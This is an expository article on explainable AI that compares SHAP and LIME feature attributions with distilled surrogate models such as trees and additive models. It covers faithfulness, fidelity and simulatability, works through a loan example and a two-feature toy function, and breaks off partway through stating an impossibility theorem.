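# Feature attributions and interpretable surrogate models as explanations of neural networks: faithfulness and simulatability

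## Two ways of explaining a network and two tests of an explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which are set by training on past examples. Its predictions are often accurate, but reading the weights tells a person almost nothing about why one input gets a high score and another a low one. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore looked for descriptions of trained networks that people can follow. Two of the most common are feature attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to one prediction, and surrogate models, which are simpler models, such as small decision trees, that imitate the network's outputs and that people read in its place. Which of them explains a network better is still an open question. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) reviewed earlier experiments in which people worked with feature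 weights or rules, and found no universal winner.

### One refused loan, explained twice

In an invented example, a bank trains a network on its past loans. The network takes four features of an applicant: the number of late payments, the debt ratio, the average age of the applicant's accounts and the number of accounts in good standing. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists the same four among the inputs to the credit models of FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The network outputs an estimated probability of repayment, and the bank approves the loan if this is 0.5 or above. One applicant has three late payments, a debt ratio of 48%, accounts six years old on average and five accounts in good standing. The network outputs 0.40, so the bank refuses the loan.

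An attribution in the style of SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the network's average output and divides the difference among the features:

| | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average output over all applicants | 0.70 |
| Three late payments | −0.22 |
| Debt ratio of 48% | −0.15 |
| Accounts six years old on average | +0.05 |
| Five accounts in good standing | +0.02 |
| Output for this applicant | 0.40 |

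A surrogate tree for the same network might have three branches:

- two late payments or fewer: lend;
- three or more late payments and a debt ratio of 40% or less: lend;
- three or more late payments and a debt ratio above 40%: refuse.

The applicant learns from the table that the late payments hurt most, followed by the debt. The table gives no threshold, so nobody can work out from it whether a debt ratio of 45% would have been low enough. The tree gives a threshold of 40%, and it also covers every other applicant. Bin Rawshan and colleagues draw the same contrast between weights, which identify the influential attributes, and rules, which state where the result changes. But the network's threshold may differ from the tree's. If the network refuses similar applicants whose ratio is above 35%, an applicant who pays off debts until the ratio reaches 39% has followed the explanation correctly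 and is refused again.

### The terms

The network in this example is the *target model*, the trained model being explained, written f. The tree is the surrogate, written g. Developers usually fit a surrogate by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of f (here, the network's decisions) instead of the true labels (who repaid). The table and the tree are both *post-hoc* explanations because they are made after f is trained and don't change it.

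The table is a *local* explanation because it covers one prediction, while the tree is *global* because it covers the whole range of inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as their example of a local question, and suggest that global explanations matter more when the aim is to gain scientific understanding or detect bias.

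A surrogate is different from a model that is interpretable in itself, though the two are easily confused. If the bank scraps the network and lets the three-branch tree decide, the same tree is no longer a surrogate, because there is no f left for it to misdescribe. FICO does something similar. According to Lipton, the company trains its credit models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models rather than explained networks. Evidence for using an interpretable model does not carry over to explaining a network with a tree, or the reverse. For example, an experiment may show that people read small trees with ease without showing that the trees describe a network correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully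 Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to be checked. They point to attention mechanisms, components of language networks that researchers took to be interpretable until later work cast doubt on this.

### Where the two families overlap

Attributions and surrogates overlap more than the loan example suggests. LIME, a method from 2016, builds a surrogate by fitting a small linear model to the target model's outputs around one input, then presents the coefficients as attribution scores. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. They define a class of "additive feature attribution methods", which includes both LIME and SHAP, in which the explanation is a baseline plus one term for each feature present. In *Which Explanation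 Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate f near one input with a linear model. The methods differ only in which inputs they count as near and how they measure error.

A global surrogate can also give an explanation that looks just like an attribution. Bin Rawshan and colleagues explained one network with a global linear surrogate and with a global tree. Multiplying each weight of the linear surrogate by an applicant's value for that feature gives a list of contributions.

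If both kinds of explanation are models of f, they differ mostly in their form and in what the reader can do with them. The additive model behind the loan table takes as inputs only whether each of this applicant's four features is present or absent. The reader therefore can't use it to predict f's output for an applicant with one late payment, but can run the tree on any applicant.

### Faithfulness and fidelity

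*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what determines the target model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "true reasoning process", but concede that there is no standard definition of such a process and no standard way to compare two of them. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation that is simpler than the model must lose some information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails.

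*Fidelity* is narrower and much easier to measure. It is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target model's on a stated set of inputs. For a decision to lend or refuse, and inputs x₁ to xₙ, it is the share of cases in which the two agree:

fidelity = (number of inputs xᵢ with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

If the bank's tree and the bank's network reach the same decision on 950 of 1,000 past applicants, the fidelity is 95% on those applicants. But many explanation methods query the network on made-up inputs, which they create by deleting features or drawing new values at random. Some of these inputs are *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data, for example an applicant with thirty accounts in good standing that were opened a month ago on average. A surrogate's fidelity on such inputs may be very different from its fidelity on real customers.

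An attribution for one applicant yields no decisions about others, so this formula does not apply to it directly. Its faithfulness needs other tests.

### Simulatability

Under Lipton's strict definition, a model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this definition and applies it to decision trees by capping their depth. No large network is simulatable in this sense, whatever explanation comes with it.

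Experimenters have mostly used a weaker sense of simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, by any method. An explanation may improve those predictions without reproducing any of the model's calculations. Unlike the stricter sense, this one lets experimenters compare an attribution with a tree, and it also applies when a computer program makes the predictions instead of a person.

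The test has two forms, both from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also gets the original output and has to name a change to the input that would produce a different one. Collecting changes that people devise themselves is laborious, so Hase and Bansal instead show participants an edited version of a known input and ask them to predict the model's output for it. For the refused applicant, the original task is to find a change that gets the loan, and the altered task is to predict the decision after the debt ratio falls to 38%. Both count as counterfactual simulation, though proposing a successful change is harder than predicting the effect of a change that someone else has made.

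Forward simulation is vulnerable to *leakage*, where an explanation reveals the output it is supposed to help people predict. The last row of the loan table, for example, gives the network's output, 0.40, so anyone who has the table can read off the refusal instead of predicting it. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME's explanations routinely leak the output, so they tested people on different inputs from the ones they had explained.

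With a surrogate, a person's success at forward simulation depends on how often the surrogate matches the network and how accurately the person applies the surrogate. Someone who always applies the tree correctly will match the network as often as the tree does, which is 95% of the time in the example. Someone who misreads the tree on one applicant in ten will match the network about 86% of the time, if the misreadings are unrelated to the tree's own errors (0.9 × 0.95, plus 0.1 × 0.05 for the cases where two mistakes cancel out). A low score may therefore mean that the surrogate has low fidelity or that it is hard to read, and an experimenter who does not report fidelity cannot tell which.

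### How the tests come apart

An explanation can be faithful and nearly useless. A printout of all the network's weights is completely faithful, but only because, as Rudin points out, a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. A very large surrogate tree has a similar problem. One with 16,384 leaves may follow the bank's network almost perfectly, and if it is balanced, it takes only fourteen questions to reach a decision on any one applicant. A reader could therefore use it for forward simulation. But nobody could understand the whole tree, and finding the change that would reverse a refusal may mean searching thousands of other leaves. Lipton also distinguished the size of a tree from the length of one path through it, and concluded that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Attributions can also be too long to understand. In *Why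 Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin say that if hundreds of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect anyone to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose that nearly all the bank's applicants with many late payments and heavy debts are tenants, and that nearly all its tenants are in that position. Then a tree that splits only on home ownership might also agree with the network on 95% of past applicants, even though the network has no input for home ownership. A person with this tree would do very well at forward simulation, but would advise a refused tenant to buy a house, which would not change the network's decision. Rudin describes a real setting where this could happen. Models that predict re-arrest mostly depend on age and criminal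 history, both of which correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses only race could match such a model's predictions fairly well and still be wrong about how the model computes them. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity on ordinary inputs but low faithfulness. Counterfactual simulation can reveal this when forward simulation cannot, provided that the changes people consider break the usual correlations.

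Both tests differ from asking people whether an explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg call how convincing an explanation is to humans its *plausibility*. They exclude human judgement from the assessment of faithfulness because people who could tell whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, so they rely on the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what produced the answers. Lipton gives a human parallel in admissions officers who attribute a decision to "leadership" or "originality", an explanation that often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

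### Where the question came from

Surrogates came first. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network as often as needed and grows a decision tree from the outputs. On four problems, including heart disease and votes in the US Congress, trees with at most 15 internal nodes matched their networks' predictions on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees' size because a close match may require a very large tree in some domains. They also wanted to show that the trees were comprehensible, but they found comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted nodes and symbols instead.

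Two decades later, researchers turned to explaining single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to match a model only near one input, because finding a global explanation that is both faithful and readable "remains a challenge for complex models". SHAP, introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among its features.

In the same two years, Lipton complained that papers were calling models interpretable without defining the word, and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation for such claims. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. *Human-grounded* evaluation also tests people, but on a simplified task, as the two simulation tests do. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people, only a measurable proxy such as a model's sparsity or TREPAN's node counts. Doshi-Velez and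 Kim thought this last level was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy.

Most researchers do not test explanations on people, despite calls to do so. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which they could confirm a human study in 128, or 0.7%. Their keyword search of titles and abstracts will have missed some studies, but they calculate that even a tenfold undercount would make the share only 7%. Many of the studies they found asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, which is a question about plausibility.

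## How SHAP, LIME and surrogate models are computed

A function small enough to check by hand can take the place of the network in every method below. Let a and b be two features that are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and let the target model be

f(a, b) = 2a + b + 4ab

The last term is an *interaction*. It adds 4 only when both features are 1, so the effect of each feature depends on the other. The four possible outputs are f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 1, f(1,0) = 2 and f(1,1) = 7, and their mean is 2.5. The prediction to explain is f(1,1). The methods give different numbers for it because of the interaction, without which they would differ only in scale and starting point.

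### The Shapley formula

The game-theory rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the features. Let v(S) be the output to expect from f when only the features in the set S are known. Starting from no features, reveal them one at a time and credit each with the change in v that it brings. The credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. For M features it is

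φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the example, v of the empty set is the mean, 2.5. If only a = 1 is known, b may be 0 or 1, so v({a}) is the average of 2 and 7, which is 4.5. Similarly, v({b}) is the average of 1 and 7, which is 4. With both features known, v is 7.

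| Order | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 | 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 |
| b, then a | 7 − 4 = 3 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 2.5 | 2 |

The mean and the two SHAP values add up to the output (2.5 + 2.5 + 2 = 7). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, no matter which other features are present, its score does not fall.

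The SHAP value of 2 for b compares knowing that b is 1 with not knowing b, so it is not the amount the output would lose if b were 0. A reader who subtracts 2 from 7 to predict the output for the input (1,0) gets 5, but f gives 2.

### Averaging out absent features

The formula leaves open how to compute v, and a network cannot run with an input missing. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, set out the three usual ways of filling the gap:

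- *Baseline* removal puts a fixed reference value in place of each absent feature.
- *Marginal* removal averages f over the values that the absent features take in the whole dataset.
- *Conditional* removal averages f only over values that occur together with the known features.

The choice of v can change the attributions a great deal. With (0,0) as the baseline, the four values of v are 0, 2, 1 and 7, and the same formula gives 4 for a and 3 for b instead of 2.5 and 2. Both pairs are correct Shapley values, because the uniqueness proof applies only after v has been chosen.

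Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average, then simplify it to the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent. According to *midr* (2025), practical implementations often use the marginal average. The two averages agree in the example because a and b are independent, but they would differ in a bank's data, where the features are not. Marginal removal would combine the refused applicant's three late payments with other customers' account histories, and some of those combinations would be off-distribution.

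Conditional removal avoids such inputs but can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose the model is simply 2a, and b is always a perfect copy of a. Knowing that b = 1 then tells us that a = 1, so conditional SHAP splits the credit equally and gives b a score of 0.5, whereas marginal SHAP gives b zero. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that when features are correlated, conditioning on one changes the distribution of the others, which alters the scores even for a linear model. Enouen and Liu still prefer the conditional average because they think the other two overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data. But the algebra determines which inputs the network uses, so if the aim is to identify those inputs, a score for an unused feature is a serious defect.

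### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs v for every set of features. Four features have 16 sets, but thirty have more than a billion, and each value of v is itself an average over many runs of the model. KernelSHAP, one of the estimation methods in Lundberg and Lee's paper, replaces the sum with a regression:

1. Draw a set of features to keep, and code it as a vector z′ with 1 for each feature present and 0 for each one absent.
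2. Estimate v for that set by running f on copies of the input in which background data fill the gaps.
3. Repeat for many sets, and give each set the weight π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where k is the number of features present and C(M, k) is the number of sets of that size.
4. Fit the linear model g(z′) = φ₀ + Σφᵢz′ᵢ by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the SHAP values.

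With four features, a set with one or three present has a weight of 1/4, and a set with two has 1/8. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the fit must be exact in those two cases. In the example, φ₀ must therefore be 2.5 and the two scores must add up to 4.5. The two remaining sets have equal weight and on their own would give 2 for a (4.5 − 2.5) and 1.5 for b (4 − 2.5), which add up to only 3.5. Least squares adds half of the missing 1 to each score, which gives 2.5 and 2 again.

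With many features, the program can only sample the sets, so its output is an estimate. Paired sampling, a common refinement, draws each set together with its complement. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares this version of KernelSHAP with PermutationSHAP, which samples orders of the features and pairs each order with its reverse. Both are exact for functions built from pairwise products, such as the example. When v splits into separate additive parts, paired PermutationSHAP recovers those parts but paired KernelSHAP does not. Two programs that estimate SHAP values can therefore return different numbers for the same model and input, even if they use the same rule for absent features.

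### LIME

LIME also fits a weighted linear model to inputs with some features switched off, but the weights depend on distance. Ribeiro and colleagues begin by translating the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME then proceeds as follows:

1. Switch off a random selection of the components to create a new input z. In an image, the program greys out the patches.
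2. Run f on z and record the output.
3. Weight z by its closeness to the original x, using the kernel exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the *kernel width*.
4. After a few thousand repetitions, select at most K components with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and fit their weights by least squares.

In the example, switching a feature off means setting it to 0. Suppose that LIME samples the four inputs equally often, measures straight-line distance and fits an intercept. The answer then depends on σ:

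| Kernel width σ | Weight of a | Weight of b | Fitted output at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (all inputs count equally) | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Approaching 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

With a large width, the fitted line gives 6 for the prediction being explained, when the model's output is 7. Lundberg and Lee object more generally that LIME's kernel is chosen heuristically and doesn't guarantee local accuracy or consistency. With a small width, the weights equal the drop in output when one feature is set to 0, which is 6 for a and 5 for b.

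The method includes no rule for choosing σ. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, point out that the version for tabular data sets it to 0.75 without explanation. When they explained a wine classifier, raising σ from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every feature weight zero. At 0.1, nearly all the sample weight falls on the original input, so the regression effectively has one data point, which a constant fits perfectly. The limit in the last row of the table is therefore correct algebraically but may be unreachable in a real program. To fix this, they draw the new inputs from a continuous distribution whose spread is σ, so that a smaller σ produces closer inputs instead of discarding most of the sample. As σ shrinks, the feature weights then approach the gradient of f, which is its rate of change in each feature.

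The choice of components also limits what can be explained. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No list of present and absent patches can explain that label, because every patch is sepia-toned.

### Eight methods as local approximations

To prove that eight attribution methods are all local linear approximations, Han and colleagues write them in one form. Choose a neighbourhood Z, which is a rule for drawing altered versions of the input x₀, and a loss ℓ, which measures how far a simple model g is from f on each of them. The explanation is the g from a class G, here the linear models, with the lowest expected loss:

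g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with the random alteration ξ drawn from Z

Some of the eight methods use squared error between outputs, and others use *gradient matching*, the squared difference between the gradients of f and g. The last column below shows each method applied to the example at (1,1), with a and b allowed to take any value where the method needs it, and absent features set to 0, following Han and colleagues.

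| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Weights of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features switched off, close inputs count more | Squared error | From 4 and 3 to 6 and 5 |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, Shapley weights | Squared error | 4 and 3 |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Squared error | 6 and 5 |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Squared error | 6 and 5 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradient matching | 6 and 5 |
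| Vanilla Gradients | Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching | 6 and 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | 4 and 3 |
| Gradient × Input | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradient matching | 6 and 5 |

Methods that stay near (1,1), or switch off one feature at a time, credit the full interaction to each feature, while methods that go all the way to (0,0) divide it between the two. The results differ because each group gives the best linear approximation for its own neighbourhood, not because either has miscalculated.

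Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem generalises this. Let d(f, G) be the worst-case error, over all possible inputs, of the best model in G. Then for any explanation g* in G, however accurate on its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least d(f, G). To prove this, we can draw the new neighbourhood from the straight line between x₀ and the input where g* has its largest error. The worst error on this line is the worst error of g* anywhere, which can't be below d(f, G) because g* is in G.

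In the example, any linear model is wrong by at least 1 on at least one of the four inputs. As its kernel narrows, LIME approaches the linear model −4 + 6a + 5b, which is exact on (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) but gives −4 at (0,0), where f gives 0.

The theorem is weaker in practice than its name suggests. It only guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, which may consist of inputs that no user will ever encounter. It is also trivial when f belongs to G, because d(f, G) is then zero. The theorem doesn't favour surrogates over attributions, because its proof makes no assumption about the form of g. It applies both to a small tree fitted to a bank's customers and to a linear model fitted around one of them.

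When f belongs to G, Han and colleagues propose checking that the method recovers f. Several methods fail this check on continuous inputs. Take the linear model 2a + b at the input a = 3, b = 1. The gradient methods that add noise return the true weights, 2 and 1. KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by its input, 6 and 1. A reader who mistakes the 6 for a slope will overestimate the effect of a small change in the input a by a factor of three.

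A surrogate for the whole network uses the same procedure with a much larger neighbourhood. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call the size of this neighbourhood *coverage* and say it trades off against fidelity and simplicity. They fitted a logistic regression to a small network's outputs inside circles of different sizes around one input. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in smaller ones.

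### Distillation into an additive model

A linear model has one slope per feature. An *additive* model has one curve per feature, which may bend in any way, and it adds up the readings:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + … + h_M(x_M)

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, distil a network into this form. They run the network on the training inputs and choose the curves that minimise the mean squared difference between its outputs and those of g. The curves are either splines, which are smooth, or sums of many small trees that each use a single feature.

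To check that such curves describe the network and not the data, they made up a function without interactions and trained a deliberately small network on samples from it. The network's typical error was 0.46. An additive model trained on the true values had an error of only 0.02, so this kind of model could fit the function almost exactly. When they distilled an additive model from the network instead, its error was 0.46 and its curves differed visibly from the true ones, because it had reproduced the network's mistakes, as a surrogate should.

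For the example, the best additive surrogate has these effects:

- a = 1 adds 2 to the mean, and a = 0 subtracts 2;
- b = 1 adds 1.5 to the mean, and b = 0 subtracts 1.5.

A reader can now look up b = 0 and predict 2.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 3 for (1,0), which is closer to the true output of 2 than the 5 obtained from the SHAP values. But for (1,1) the surrogate gives 6, while the SHAP values add up to the correct 7. The surrogate is off by 1 on each of the four inputs. Since the variance of f is 7.25, the surrogate reproduces a share R² = 1 − 1/7.25, or about 0.86, of that variance.

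No choice of curves can do better here. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove in general that when features are independent, the best additive approximation of f is the sum of its *partial dependence* curves, each measured from its mean. The height of the curve for a at a = 1 is the average output when a is set to 1 in every row of the data and the other features are left alone. In the example this is 4.5, which is 2 above the mean. Subtracting the best additive approximation from f leaves pure interaction, which is +1 at (1,1) and (0,0) and −1 at (1,0) and (0,1). This remainder averages zero over b at any fixed a, and over a at any fixed b, so a curve that depends on one feature cannot capture any of it. The missing 14% of the variance therefore comes from the additive form, not from a fault in the fitting.

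Averaging SHAP values leads to the same curves. The SHAP values for all four inputs are:

| Input (a, b) | SHAP value of a | SHAP value of b |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2.5 | 2 |
| (1,0) | 1.5 | −2 |
| (0,1) | −2.5 | 1 |
| (0,0) | −1.5 | −1 |

The SHAP value for a averages 2 across the two inputs with a = 1, which matches a's effect in the additive surrogate. The SHAP value for b averages 1.5 across the two inputs with b = 1, which also matches the surrogate. They match because a SHAP value is the feature's own effect plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) derives for independent features. At (1,1) the interaction is +1, so a's SHAP value is 2 + 0.5. At (1,0) the interaction is −1, so the value is 2 − 0.5. The +0.5 and −0.5 cancel when averaged over b.

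The additive surrogate can thus be computed from a full set of SHAP explanations but not from a single one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) bounds the error of this surrogate. If each feature's SHAP values hardly vary with the other features in some region, to within an error ε, then the additive model built from their averages has a mean squared error of at most d²ε there, where d is the number of features. In the example, every SHAP value lies 0.5 from its average, so the mean squared deviation ε is 0.25. With two features, the bound is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the error found above. A user can therefore judge whether an additive summary is safe by checking how widely the SHAP values scatter around their average.

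### When features are correlated

The match between averaged SHAP values and the additive surrogate depends on the features being independent. If f stays the same but (1,1) makes up half of the data, (0,1) and (0,0) a quarter each, and (1,0) never occurs, the mean output rises to 3.75. In this data a is 1 only when b is 1, so ab equals a on every input that occurs. The model 6a + b then reproduces f exactly on these inputs, and its effect for a = 1, measured from the mean, is 3.

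Marginal SHAP gives a different value for a, 2.5 whenever a = 1. To remove b, it averages over all values of b in the data, including 0, so it runs f on the input (1,0), which never occurs. Conditional SHAP never uses (1,0), but its value of 2.625 does not match either.

| Input (a, b) | Share of data | f | Best additive surrogate | Sum of averaged marginal SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 50% | 7 | 7 | 6.83 |
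| (0,1) | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1.83 |
| (0,0) | 25% | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| (1,0) | 0% | 2 | 6 | 4.50 |

The surrogate has perfect fidelity on the data but is wrong by 4 at (1,0), the one input missing from the data. Averaged SHAP values are slightly wrong on every input in the data, but they are less wrong than the surrogate at (1,0) because they are computed using the model's output there. The surrogate is therefore better for predicting ordinary cases, while averaged SHAP values are better for predicting the effect of breaking the correlation.

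*Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) states the equal-shares rule for KernelSHAP when features are independent and notes that no rule as simple holds when they are dependent. Selbæk and Hammer offer a practical warning sign of dependence. With independent features, multiplying the partial dependence curves by fitted coefficients cannot improve their sum. In the correlated example, the sum improves when the curve for a is stretched by a fifth and the curve for b is shrunk to a third, which is the best fit. An improvement on held-out data therefore suggests dependence, though they caution that a badly estimated curve can also produce one.

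Tan and colleagues saw the effect of correlated features in bicycle rental data. They doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, left the "feels like" temperature unchanged, trained a new network and distilled it into a surrogate. The surrogate's curves for both temperatures, which have a correlation of 0.988, showed a bump. This may not be an error in the explanation, because the retrained network could have used either temperature, and the experiment cannot separate the network's behavior from the surrogate's approximation of it.

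### Tree extraction

A tree can represent the interaction that an additive model has to leave out. Splitting the example first on a and then on b gives four leaves with the values 0, 1, 2 and 7, which is f itself. The predictions that a reader could make from each kind of explanation are:

| Input (a, b) | f | SHAP values for (1,1), subtracted | LIME for (1,1), narrow kernel | Additive surrogate | Tree of depth two |
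|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 2.5 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The tree works because the example is small. With thirty yes-or-no features, a tree would need more than a billion leaves to separate every input, so a practical algorithm has to choose which splits to make.

Ordinary tree learning runs short of data as it goes deeper, because each split divides the remaining examples. A surrogate need not accept this, since the network can label as many new inputs as one likes. TREPAN already made use of that in 1995. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed a version with a convergence proof. Their algorithm works as follows:

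1. Fit a distribution P to the training inputs. P is a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and within each cluster the features are independent.
2. Start with a single leaf that predicts the most common output of f.
3. For each leaf, draw n new inputs from the part of P that reaches it, and label them with f.
4. For every feature i and threshold t, estimate how much the split xᵢ ≤ t would reduce the mixture of labels in the leaf. Carry out the best split in the tree.
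5. Repeat until the tree has the desired size or no split brings any gain.

The measure in step 4 is the *Gini impurity*. For the inputs that satisfy a set of conditions C, it is

H(f, C) = (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C]

with the sum over all labels y. It is zero when every input in the region has the same label. The gain of a split is the impurity of the leaf minus the impurities of its two children.

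Step 3 is the *active sampling*. The conditions on the way to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, and together the intervals form a box. The algorithm computes how much of each Gaussian cluster lies in the box and picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount. It then draws each feature from the part of its bell curve inside the interval, so every draw lands in the right leaf. The older "born-again" trees used rejection sampling, which draws from all of P and discards inputs that miss the leaf, so deep leaves received few new inputs. Bastani and colleagues' main test, a model of diabetes risk, had 404 training patients. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, which would leave about 25 patients per leaf, whereas active sampling supplied 1,000 inputs for each. The clusters only approximate real patients, though, and may generate combinations of features that no patient has.

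The *exact greedy tree* T* is the tree the algorithm would build if it knew all the probabilities under P instead of estimating them. By the theorem, for any ε and δ above zero, there is an n large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs drawn from P. The proof assumes that P has a continuous, bounded density on a bounded region, that the best split and the best label are never tied, and that the trees are complete down to a fixed depth. The theorem does not give the n required.

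The practical benefit is stability. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model and compared them in pairs, 52% of corresponding nodes were identical with n = 2,000 and 67% with n = 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. A user who runs the extraction twice is therefore less likely to get different explanations, although a third of the nodes still differed at the larger sample size.

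Convergence to T* does not guarantee that T* is close to the network. Suppose the tree for the example is limited to one split and predicts the average output in each leaf. Splitting on a removes 4 of the 7.25 units of variance and splitting on b removes 2.25, so T* splits on a. It predicts 4.5 whenever a = 1, although f gives 2 or 7. Its R² is 0.55, compared with 0.86 for the additive surrogate, and drawing more samples would not change the prediction of 4.5.

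Allowing more splits does not always help, because a greedy algorithm chooses each split by its immediate gain. Consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Splitting on either feature gives zero gain, since both leaves still contain equal numbers of zeros and ones. T* therefore stops at a single leaf and matches the model on half of the inputs, while a tree of depth two would match it on all of them. This case falls outside the theorem's assumptions because all the possible first splits tie, but it shows how poor an exact greedy tree can be. The only way to tell whether an extracted tree has this problem is to measure its fidelity to the network.

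## What can be proved about what each explanation tells a reader

In the example f(a, b) = 2a + b + 4ab, it is possible to work out exactly how much a reader learns from a SHAP explanation. Suppose the reader doesn't know the formula, but knows how a and b are distributed, the output f(1,1) = 7 and its SHAP values, 2.5 for a and 2 for b. The two scores add up to 4.5, so the mean output is 2.5 and the three unknown outputs add up to 3. The scores differ by 0.5, and by the Shapley formula this makes f(1,0) larger than f(0,1) by exactly 1. Nothing more follows. The reader has two equations for three unknowns, and very different models satisfy both:

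| Model | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative A | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alternative B | 7 | 8 | 7 | −12 |

In alternative B, changing b from 1 to 0 raises the output from 7 to 8, even though b has a SHAP value of +2. With thirty yes-or-no features, the reader would have thirty equations for more than a billion unknown outputs.

### Identical scores, opposite behaviour

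Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of ambiguity into a general theorem. It applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if it has what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, so that its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on the background data.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

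Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. LIME and plain gradients do not.

The reader's task is to decide between two possible behaviours of the model as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The reader may use any rule to turn the scores into an answer. Let the sensitivity and the specificity be the rule's lowest chances of a correct answer over all the falling models and all the rising models respectively. The theorem is that

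sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

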